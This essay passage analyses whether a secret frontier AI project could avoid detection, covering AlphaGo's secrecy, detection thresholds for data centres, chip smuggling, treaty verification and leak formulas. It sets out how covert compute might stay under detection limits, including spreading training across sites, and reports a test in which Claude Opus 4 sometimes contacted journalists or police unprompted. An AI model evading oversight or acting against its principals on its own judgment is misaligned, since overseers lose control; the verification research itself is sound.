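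The announcement came 110 days, or almost 16 weeks, after the match ended. Peer review accounts for half of that wait. *Nature* received the paper 33 days after the match, accepted it 55 days later, and published it about three weeks after that. The full holding period was probably somewhat longer than 16 weeks, because DeepMind believed before the match that AlphaGo could beat any other available program.

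In the Master games, DeepMind hid who had built the system but showed everyone what it could do, so there was hardly a holding period once the games began. Over one week, an unknown account on two Chinese-language and Korean Go sites won 60 games without a loss, three of them against Ke Jie, one of the best players in China. Professionals could see the strength of the play straight away, and Chinese media suspected a computer, as IBTimes UK reported. On 4 January, Hassabis admitted that the player was a new version of AlphaGo. A secret group could test a system in the same way, but doing so would reveal that the system existed.

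### Google's unannounced chips

For the October match, DeepMind ran AlphaGo on 1,202 CPUs (general-purpose processors) and 176 GPUs (graphics chips that perform many calculations at once). When AlphaGo won its first game against Lee in March, Business Insider reported the same figures for that game, but they came from the *Nature* paper and described the October match.

Google had switched to its own chips. Two months after the Seoul match, Jouppi's *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (2016) revealed that AlphaGo had used Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google designed for machine learning. Google had begun what Jouppi called a "stealthy project" several years earlier, and the chips had been running in its data centres for more than a year. They did about ten times as much work per watt as the alternatives. Data Center Knowledge's *Google Has Built Its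 Own Custom Chip for AI Servers* (2016) reported that the announcement was the first time Google had shared anything about the hardware behind its AI.

Google kept the TPU secret for longer than AlphaGo: several years counting from the start of the design, and more than a year counting from the first working chips. This secrecy also misled people about AlphaGo, since anyone who estimated the program's computing power from the published number of GPUs would have had the wrong kind of chip and the wrong number. Google could keep the secret because it already bought and built computers on a huge scale, so a new board in its own racks attracted no attention. A newly founded group would not have that advantage.

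The amount of hardware AlphaGo needed also fell quickly. DeepMind later reported that the Master version ran on a single machine with four TPUs. By then the program also had better training data. According to Andy Okun, who covered AlphaGo's 2017 match against Ke in China, Silver explained that DeepMind had trained the new version entirely on games that earlier versions had played against themselves.

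### Was it ten years early?

DeepMind has always presented AlphaGo as arriving much earlier than experts expected. In one version of the January announcement, Hassabis and Silver wrote that experts had expected a win over an elite professional to take at least another ten years. Hassabis (2026) still writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the win over Lee came a decade before many experts thought possible.

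The evidence for this is thin. The *Nature* paper cites three works for the statement that a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Two appeared in 2000 and 2002, and a forecast of "at least a decade" from either year would have been correct, because the match took place in 2015. The third, the 2014 *Wired* article, gives the forecast of only one person, Coulom, though he was a leading expert who had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs.

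Others expected superhuman Go sooner. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published the day before the match with Lee, collects several examples. Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, whose team essentially solved a form of two-player poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling answered five years at most. About a year before the announcement, game-AI experts at a gathering generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar organization could speed up progress. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off.

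Brundage also argued that most comparisons between AlphaGo and older programs were unfair, because DeepMind had put far more staff and hardware into AlphaGo. DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two working on its Go program. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and Brundage could find no other Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. Across the versions DeepMind tested, extra hardware alone raised the rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results against each other. A gap of 800 points means the stronger side should win about 99 per cent of games. He noted that with a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone.

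That last comparison slightly understates AlphaGo's strength, because DeepMind gave the one-GPU version two seconds per move and Crazy Stone five. Hardware can't be the whole explanation. On a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and it beat Crazy Stone 77 per cent of the time after giving it four free moves. Facebook's program used up to 64 GPUs, eight times as many, and reached only the level of a strong amateur. DeepMind's larger team and the value network must have made much of the difference.

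Other programs were improving quickly too. Facebook's had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of the program Zen did even better in January 2016, reportedly by adding neural networks. The announcement of AlphaGo also exaggerated one part of the jump. Hassabis compared AlphaGo's 57 per cent accuracy at predicting moves with a previous record of 44 per cent, the Edinburgh result, but his own company had published a figure of 55 per cent a year earlier. AlphaGo had therefore improved on published work by two points on this measure, rather than thirteen. The *Nature* paper correctly calls 44.4 per cent the best result from *other* research groups.

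Longer histories of computer Go don't settle the dispute. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, a page for AI Impacts, found that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play, which she dates to 2017. Progress was slow on average, but the final stretch could still have been fast, and the page does not separate strong amateurs from professionals. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measures sudden improvements in years of normal progress. Between 1984 and 2018, no improvement in the best chess program's rating exceeded ten years of progress, and the most notable one, in 2008, equaled four. A ten-year jump in Go would therefore be unusual for a board game, though not impossible.

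Brundage's estimate seems about right. He thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend that small teams had set, and that people should have expected a gain like that once a large company joined. He was unsure whether it was ahead at all after a proper adjustment for effort, data and hardware. AlphaGo surprised Coulom but surprised Bowling much less, so whether it counts as a surprise release depends on which informed outsiders we ask.

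The second surprise, the win over Lee, was easier to foresee because DeepMind had by then published how AlphaGo's strength rose with computing power. Within about six weeks of disclosure, Brundage, an outsider, had extended that trend to the longer thinking times of the Seoul match. He found that more computing alone might bring AlphaGo to about Lee's level, and he gave it a very good chance of winning. His forecast was better than that of Lee, one of the best players alive, who was confident that he would win.

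### From a board game to a secret AI project

AlphaGo supports the weak conclusion from the first section. A known company had a system well beyond anything public and kept quiet about it for about four months, while dozens of people knew. The public already had the papers, the stated goal and, from November, a hint from the chief executive. The case does not resemble an unknown group hiding for years. Anyone guessing in 2015 which organisation would first beat a professional at Go could have made a short list that included DeepMind.

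DeepMind wanted the credit and published as soon as the journal was ready. A company that preferred to stay silent could presumably have kept such a system secret for longer than the four months. The holding periods of language models are better evidence of how long companies keep general-purpose systems secret.

Go was also unusually easy to work on in private. The rules give an exact score and a program can play against itself, so DeepMind needed no outside player until it wanted a professional opponent. The hardware was also small by current standards. According to *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, the value network took a week to train on 50 GPUs. A good graphics chip of the time managed roughly 5 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so training it took at most about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than one five-hundred-thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP in a frontier training run today. Fifty GPUs are easy to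 hide in an office, but a frontier run needs tens of thousands of much faster chips.

Brundage raised a hypothetical that would support the secret-project argument better than the actual history does. If nobody had tried AlphaGo's methods until ten or twenty years later, the same algorithms running on better hardware might have taken computer Go from amateur to superhuman strength in a single step. This would have been a hardware overhang followed by an engineering-only advance, and a much bigger shock. But it requires good published ideas to go untried for a decade. In Go, researchers in Edinburgh and at Google had independently tried deep networks by the end of 2014, and Facebook was competing with them by 2015.

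## What cannot easily be hidden: chips, power and buildings

A group building a frontier model has to buy, power, cool and house tens of thousands of AI chips. Outsiders can therefore test part of premise 4, that the group can stay unnoticed long enough to succeed, even if no one inside the project talks.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might enforce an international AI agreement, describes how few companies supply AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. At roughly $30,000 each, 10,000 H100 chips cost $300 million, and an order of that size leaves records with the sellers.

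Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, as much electricity as roughly 8,000 American homes. Nearly all of it turns into heat, which the owner has to remove with equipment outside the building or on its roof. Larger sites usually need new construction, which involves permits, builders and a grid connection or generators. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the most promising things for inspectors to check, partly because frontier AI depends on this hardware.

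### How Epoch AI finds data centres

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes a map of large AI data centres. Its researchers start from news, rumours and existing databases, then look for building permits, company documents and satellite images that confirm the details. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how they estimate computing power from a photograph. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, measure the fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From that they work out the power consumption and then estimate the number of chips. The cooling estimate alone can be too high or too low by a factor of two.

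The map includes Prometheus, a data centre that Meta is building in New Albany, Ohio, partly in weatherproof tents. Epoch estimated its power capacity at 691 MW and its cost at $18 billion, using land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of the cooling equipment. Its researchers also combined images of the turbines and batteries at Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, with posts by Elon Musk, and concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running there.

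As of November 2025, the sites on the map held about 15 per cent of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch looked for the largest sites and left out most others, so the remaining 85 per cent is not necessarily secret. It warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a lot of compute, and that some are too obscure to appear in any news report or database. This method would miss a project that nobody has mentioned, unless its site is big enough for someone to notice.

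Epoch has had more success in tracing chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could assign 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its count to a company. Another 1.12 million are in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Any hidden cluster is probably much smaller, since one group would have to own nearly all the missing chips to reach that limit.

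### The smallest visible data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small an AI data centre can get before outsiders can no longer tell it from an ordinary building. Their answer depends mostly on the cooling:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | A large industrial site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, on a building that can be as small as 2,000 square metres |
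| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has a row of cooling towers beside a small building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so smaller facilities lack this clue. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

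These judgements come from published work rather than detection trials. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the test did not cover sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

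A search of a whole country also has to avoid false alarms. A program that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million ordinary buildings would produce 10,000 of them. Satellite images therefore work best as a first filter, and investigators then need other evidence about each flagged building.

Electricity records could help reveal a hidden data centre, if power companies cooperate. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But so do aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the American government has identified. There are also between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, most of them unrelated to secret AI projects. A steady 10 MW load is therefore evidence of a large operation, but not of what kind. Vibration and noise sensors have to be close to a site, so they can help confirm a suspicion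 but can't be used to search a whole country.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner who actively conceals a site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents there. They think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide, and say they have not investigated active concealment enough, so 100,000 is not a measured limit.

### What 10,000 chips can do

A facility at the edge of easy detection is still useful for training. Suppose a group runs 10,000 H100s for one year and gets 40 per cent of their full speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run training job:

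10,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is roughly a quarter of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. The same cluster could repeat GPT-4's training, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, in two months. A real project would have less compute for its final run, because it would also need compute for experiments and failed runs, and could hardly devote a whole year to one final run.

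The group could therefore have come close to the frontier of 2025 from a building that satellites might just miss, but staying close would get harder each year. Suppose that each year the largest training runs grow fourfold and better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third. After two years, the cluster's yearly output would be less than 2 per cent of the compute used in the largest run. Yet it could train a system as capable as Grok 4 in a little over five months, because better methods would have cut the compute needed to a ninth.

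More efficient methods make the hidden group more capable, but they do not make its releases more surprising. Known companies can use the same published methods on far more hardware, so they have probably already released whatever the hidden group has just become able to build.

Methods that need less compute are a more serious problem for anyone who worries about dangerous systems regardless of who builds them first. The strictest treaty proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would pass that limit in less than ten months, and they fit in the container in the last row of the table. If Byrnes's guess about brain-like AI is right, a project might need only ten H100s, which would use about as much power as four electric ovens. Outsiders would have essentially no physical evidence of a project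 that small.

Better chips make detection harder too. Cooling equipment reveals only how much heat a building gives off, and newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. A 10 MW building that once held 10,000 H100-equivalents can hold more with each chip generation, so the detection threshold, measured in compute, will probably rise.

### Training spread over many sites

A group can spread its chips across several sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step over very fast connections, so developers put them close together. With low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the copies synchronise only occasionally. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could in principle do the work of one site with 10,000, with some loss of efficiency.

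Nobody has publicly shown that this works at the frontier. Covenant-72B, a language model trained this way, used about 20 copies and performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. A frontier run split into small units would need hundreds or thousands of copies. The methods are improving, though, and the size of the smallest detectable building matters less if a project can use many buildings.

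Splitting the work across several sites does not reduce the number of chips, the total electricity or the money needed, and each extra site needs staff and maintenance. Several proposals for AI treaties therefore put more weight on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for data centres.

### Missing chips

Export controls give some idea of how well governments track chips in practice. The United States forbids the sale of its best AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest of the estimate is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

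Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that Nvidia has repeatedly said it sees no sign of its chips reaching China on a large scale. The article also shows how much can still become public. Outsiders learned the number of planned data centres, the number and type of chips, and the main location, but not where the chips would come from.

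Individual documented cases tend to be much smaller than Epoch's total. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. At $30,000 per chip, that is around 450 chips, far fewer than a frontier project needs. C4ADS also discusses Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Journalists noticed purchases that large, but it remained unclear who ultimately owns the company.

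Even a whole country's total compute is uncertain, because it is hard to observe and has to be estimated indirectly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* sets out to count every chip that China could have obtained, while a companion article estimates the total from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models.

The smuggling figures are evidence that large chip purchases don't always come to light. They are weaker evidence of a secret project, because smuggled chips can be used for ordinary commercial work in a publicly known data centre. The scale of the smuggling also suggests a state or an established industry with many buyers, rather than one small private group.

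### Plan A and the last 1.5 per cent

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario describing a policy called Plan A, gives the most ambitious recent estimate of how much hardware could stay hidden. Axios' *First look* (9 July 2026) summarised it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms control deal between the United States and China. Both governments would control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can audit.

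According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the planners estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. The figure of 98.5 per cent is close to the pessimistic end of this range. The planners had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they remain very uncertain about the numbers.

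Even a small hidden share can be a large amount of hardware. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so hiding 1.5 per cent would mean hiding 3 million. In the branch where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000. Running at 40 per cent of full speed for a year, those chips would perform 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twelve times Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. Even under a strict treaty, a government might still have a secret project that would have been enormous by 2025 standards.

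The planners expect such a project to advance slowly because openly known AI research would have about 200 times as much hardware. Astral Codex Ten reports their estimate that a project with this much hidden compute would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. One reader asked why it would take so long, since the open race in the same scenario was only about a year from superintelligence when the pause began. The reader also pointed out that Plan A makes nearly all AI research public. The planners replied that compute is a key driver of progress, but agreed that the covert project's speed also depends on how much of the research reaches it.

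How long a project can stay hidden depends on how much progress comes from hardware and how much from ideas. A critic in the discussion of AI 2040, citing Byrnes, argued that limits on giant clusters could fail if researchers published a much more efficient learning algorithm. Another reader thought a small laboratory was unlikely to find one because, by their own estimate, about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of compute. Outsiders have little to check that estimate against, because AI companies do not publish their internal rates of improvement. Another participant noted that chips may wear out in about five years, in which case a ten-year project would need to keep finding replacements.

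*What Plan A Cannot Verify* credits the plan with unusual rigour about things inspectors can count, but doubts that counting is enough. When the records don't add up, an official still has to decide whether the gap is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. A missing 1 per cent could be either, and the official may have political reasons to prefer one answer.

More importantly for secret projects today, the treaty and the inspectors do not exist. Koopmanschap and Barten also write about a hypothetical agreement, and they leave out legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles. The 98.5 per cent estimate describes what two powerful governments could do together with access to confidential sales records, whereas Epoch's researchers rely on public documents and photographs. If we count each of the world's 20.2 million chips as one H100, Epoch's median estimate for smuggling is about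 3 per cent of the total, twice the share that Plan A expects to miss.

### The building is visible but the work is not

Physical evidence about the best-known AI companies is plentiful, but it does not show what their chips are being used for. The location of Colossus 2 is public, and in September 2026 Epoch ranked it as the largest operating AI data centre in the world, at about 946 MW. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether its chips are serving customers, running experiments or training an undisclosed model. The traffic between chips during training stays inside the building. Outsiders often do not know whose work a data centre is running either, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch notes in 404 Media's report that these arrangements are sometimes secret.

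A project that needs 10 MW would take up about 1 per cent of Colossus 2. The owner could start it without buying chips, applying for a permit or increasing the electricity bill. Photographs of a company's data centres set an upper limit on the compute it could have used, which helps outsiders reject the wildest claims about secret models. But for a company with close to a gigawatt, that limit is too high to rule out much.

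A famous company could do this work in plain sight, but an unknown private group has no such cover. To train at the scale of the 2025 frontier, it would need hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars and a site near or above the size at which satellite detection starts to work. If it rented the chips instead, the data centre's owner would know that an unfamiliar customer was paying for 10,000 of them. None of these clues would prove what the group was doing, and with no inspectors looking for it, a site of this size might go unexamined for a long time. But the group would have to be lucky for all of the clues to be overlooked.

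Governments are better placed than private groups to hide a large project, because they can restrict access to their sites and explain a large building as something else. This advantage shrinks as the project grows. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an American programme could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled the private sector's AI hardware and spent the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at their peak. At 40 per cent of full speed, that run would occupy about 16 million H100s for a year, most of the world's present stock. The companies that gave up the chips and their customers would notice. A government probably could not hide a programme of this size, though it could keep the results secret.

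## How secrets get out: leaks, whistleblowers and required reports

A secret project needs people as well as chips, and those people may reveal it. Premise 4 fails if one employee takes convincing evidence to a newspaper, even if the group has disguised its building well. It can also fail if the law requires the owner to report the work to an agency that publishes what it learns.

### Three secrets that lasted for years

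Governments have kept some large technical achievements from the public for a long time:

| Secret | People involved | How long the public did not know | Who knew or guessed earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American atomic bomb | About 130,000 at the peak, many of whom did not know its purpose | About three years, 1942–1945 | Soviet intelligence and a few members of Congress |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | Three mathematicians and some colleagues | 27 years, 1970–1997 | American intelligence |
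| The F-117 stealth aircraft | Thousands of Lockheed and Air Force staff | Ten years, 1978–1988 | Journalists, who knew roughly what it was but not what it looked like |

The Manhattan Project leaked constantly, leading to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists post *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. In March 1944, a columnist in the *Cleveland Press* described a closed town in New Mexico run by a scientist called Oppenheimer. Members of Congress had heard a good deal about the project from their constituents, according to a memorandum by the under secretary of war (Patterson, 1945).

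The leaks did not expose the bomb, because few people could infer its existence from the separate details. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that many employees learned what they had been working on from radio reports about Hiroshima. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, only eight legislators knew what the money was for when Congress authorised $800 million in 1944. A year earlier, Senator Harry Truman had come across a suspicious plant in Washington state while investigating war spending, and the secretary of war telephoned to ask him to leave it alone.

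Soviet intelligence had better sources in the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who passed on details of the bomb's design from Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. Flyorov had drawn his conclusion from the missing physics papers, without a spy. American officials didn't know how much they had lost. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes an internal history from 1944 in which officials claimed to have stopped any substantial information from getting out. Officials' belief that their project is secure is therefore poor evidence of its security.

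The British cryptographers had much less to hide because they needed no factory or unusual purchases. That makes them the closest historical match to Byrnes's small group with a new algorithm. James Ellis worked out the principle of public-key cryptography in 1970, Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret until December 1997, long after academics had published the same ideas.

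The F-117 was closer to an engineering-only advance. Lockheed's engineers designed its shape using equations that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in Moscow in 1962. Anyone could read the theory, but outsiders did not know how well an aircraft based on it would work. In 1980 the American defence secretary admitted that stealth research existed. In 1986 an F-117 crashed near Bakersfield, California, and reporters guessed what it was when the Air Force sealed off the site. A toy company sold a model of the aircraft the same year and got the shape completely wrong. An AI company with an unreleased model is in a similar position.

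In all three cases the government chose when to confirm the secret, and anyone who revealed it earlier risked prison. A private AI company can fire or sue an employee who talks, but it can't normally rely on laws that protect state secrets. These cases are therefore better evidence about government programmes than about companies or private groups.

### The secrets missing from the record

Historians can study only secrets that have come out. If a government is still hiding a project from the 1970s, that project can't appear in the table. The problem is worse for recent secrets. One that began in 2020 can be public in October 2026 only if it lasted less than seven years, while one that began in 1970 could have lasted for decades. A list of recent scandals therefore makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. A list of famous successes has the opposite bias, because it rarely includes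 secrets that came out quickly.

Recent secrets would look short-lived even if secrets lasted as long as ever, because we haven't yet heard about the long-lived ones. This matters for the common claim that secrets no longer last. A 2015 post on Just Security, a website about national security law, argues that their "half-life" is falling and that governments should expect some to come out within months or a few years. It notes that anyone can now publish documents without a newspaper's help, and that intelligence agencies depend more on contractors, who change employers often. These reasons are plausible, but the post doesn't measure how long secrets last.

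The post is more useful on how intelligence agencies and technology companies differ. Its writer worked on a White House review of surveillance after Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency (NSA), gave the agency's files to journalists. None of the many intelligence staff the writer spoke to regarded Snowden as a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that over 90 per cent of employees there would. AI companies hire from the same pool as other technology companies, so their staff are probably more willing to leak than the NSA's.

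### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. Suppose that N people know it, and that each has the same small chance p of giving it away in any one year, by accident or on purpose. Grimes, a physicist, gives the probability L that the secret has come out after t years as

L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

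(1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep quiet for a year, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one of them talks. Grimes uses the bracket as the average number of leaks per year. Multiplying it by t gives the expected number of leaks over the whole period, and e raised to minus that number is the chance of no leak.

To estimate p, he took three scandals that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had an even chance of coming out by the time it did:

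| Scandal | People | Years until exposure | Resulting p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10^-6 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10^-6 |
| Faulty forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10^-4 |

With the lowest of these values, 1,000 people have a 0.41 per cent chance of a leak in any one year. Over five years, the expected number of leaks is 0.02, so the chance of exposure is about 2 per cent. For 100,000 people, the yearly chance is 33.6 per cent and the expected number of leaks over five years is 1.68, so the chance of exposure over that period is about 81 per cent.

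An AI laboratory probably leaks far more readily than that. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 insiders has an even chance of leaking its secret within a year, which doesn't seem extreme given how often reporters have learned about unreleased models. The formula then gives a p of about 0.0012, or one person in 850 each year, which is nearly 300 times the PRISM figure of one in 245,000.

The square bracket in the formula is a probability and can't exceed 1, which caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 63 per cent, however many people know the secret. The more natural choice for the average number of leaks is N × p, which has no such ceiling. With that change, the chance of exposure for 100,000 people over five years rises from 81 to 87 per cent, and the laboratory's p is about 170 times the PRISM figure instead of nearly 300. The result for 1,000 people at the lowest p hardly changes.

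Grimes's original paper also mistakenly showed the chance of exposure, L, eventually falling as the people who knew the secret died. L is the chance that the secret has already come out, so later deaths can't reduce it. His *Correction*, published in March 2016, adds up the yearly chances over time as the number of insiders changes. The worked cases above assume a constant number of insiders, so the correction does not affect them.

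### How many people really know?

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only exposed secrets, that three cases are too few, and that these three have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, openly published their results in medical journals. Hagen also thinks that the size of an institution's staff is a bad measure of how many people know its secrets. Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA's programmes in 1965 as participants in a faked Moon landing, but Hagen suggests that such a hoax might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth.

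Grimes deliberately overcounted the people who knew each secret, to get a low p and give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. If only 1,000 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, p would be 30 times higher, and a group of 1,000 would have a 44 per cent chance of exposure in five years rather than 2 per cent. Grimes also used only secrets that had been exposed, which raises p by making people look more likely to talk than they are. Nobody knows which error is larger, so Grimes's p is not a reliable lower limit.

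The formula's result for the Manhattan Project also depends on who counts as an insider. With 130,000 insiders, three years and Grimes's lowest p, it gives a 71 per cent chance of exposure. If only 1,000 people understood that they were building an atomic bomb, it gives about 1 per cent. To apply the formula to an AI company, a forecaster therefore has to know how many employees understand what an unreleased model can do, which may be many fewer than work on it.

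The formula is more useful for comparing secrets than for predicting when one will come out. DeepMind's match with Fan Hui stayed secret for 16 weeks, and perhaps 50 people knew about it. Even with the laboratory's high p of 0.0012, the chance of a leak in that time was less than 2 per cent. We can therefore infer little from their silence about whether a thousand people could keep a secret for two years.

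### Replacing the people who could talk

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* expects AI workers to make secrets easier to keep by reducing the number of human insiders. A handful of researchers could direct thousands of AI workers to do work that now takes hundreds of engineers. The company could record everything the AI workers did, restrict what each one knew and erase their memories. The paper expects these measures to have few drawbacks with AI systems, whereas people would refuse them or work badly under them.

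In the example of the leaky laboratory, reducing the number of insiders from 1,000 to 50 lowers the yearly chance of exposure from 50 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, depending on which version of the formula we use. This assumes that the other 950 people never learned the secret. Employees who move to another team still know it, so a company would have to cut the number of insiders before the breakthrough. But until AI systems can do most of the research, the company needs many of the people it would like to exclude.

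The essay's writer takes several other objections seriously:

- A company might need interactions with customers to train powerful models, and would then have to offer an up-to-date model to the public.
- Foreign spies, particularly from China, would probably find out anyway, so governments would have less reason to keep the work covert.
- A more important development gives each insider a stronger reason to speak. In Grimes's terms, p rises as N falls.
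- Companies need continual investment, which is easier to attract with a popular product.

The writer responds to the objection about investment by pointing out that OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 and that energy companies paid for the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia themselves. The writer also suggests that a company could keep selling weaker models, or give a few rich customers, such as trading firms, limited access to better ones. The two funding examples don't quite answer the objection, because OpenAI had one of the most popular products in history when it raised the money, and the Gorgon investors knew they were paying for a gas plant. A company that hid its best model from the public would probably have to show it to its largest investors, which would add to the number of insiders.

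One reviewer of the essay doubted that companies would reorganise in this way, because they respect their employees' wishes and are slow to change. The writer found these points reasonable but thought determined senior managers could still do it. A team that suddenly shrank might not alarm outsiders, since the company could say it was cutting costs.

The AI workers might leak secrets themselves. In a test that Anthropic reported in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote to journalists or law enforcement when it had access to email, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and instructions to act boldly. Companies can train against this behaviour, but replacing a person with a model doesn't automatically remove a possible leaker. Detailed records of the AI workers' activity would also give a human whistleblower better evidence than colleagues' recollections.

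### Would anyone believe a whistleblower?

Grimes assumes a single leak is enough to expose a secret. The 1,500 investigations in the Manhattan Project suggest otherwise, and Hagen has more recent examples. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, revealed that it was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Thomas Drake and William Binney, who had worked at the NSA, also raised the alarm. None of them got the surveillance accepted as fact. Snowden did in 2013 because he brought documents. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, had to try repeatedly before anyone took much notice.

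An AI researcher could have the same difficulty. The essay's writer imagines one announcing online that an intelligence explosion has begun and that the company's AI can greatly speed up research. Most readers would probably dismiss this as hype, because people in the industry make similar claims all the time. The writer thinks a report that an AI had caused real harm might get more attention.

A commenter on the essay suggested that a company could encourage false rumours of breakthroughs so that people would ignore a real one. The commenter also thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as the model's research results, logs of its work or a lot of internal correspondence. The writer then became somewhat more optimistic that a whistleblower could be credible, and advised potential whistleblowers to plan what evidence they would need and whom they would contact.

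Outsiders can therefore hear of a secret long before they believe it. An unsupported rumour does not end the holding period, but it can still warn rivals and intelligence agencies. They may investigate a claim that newspapers ignore, and they have more ways to check it.

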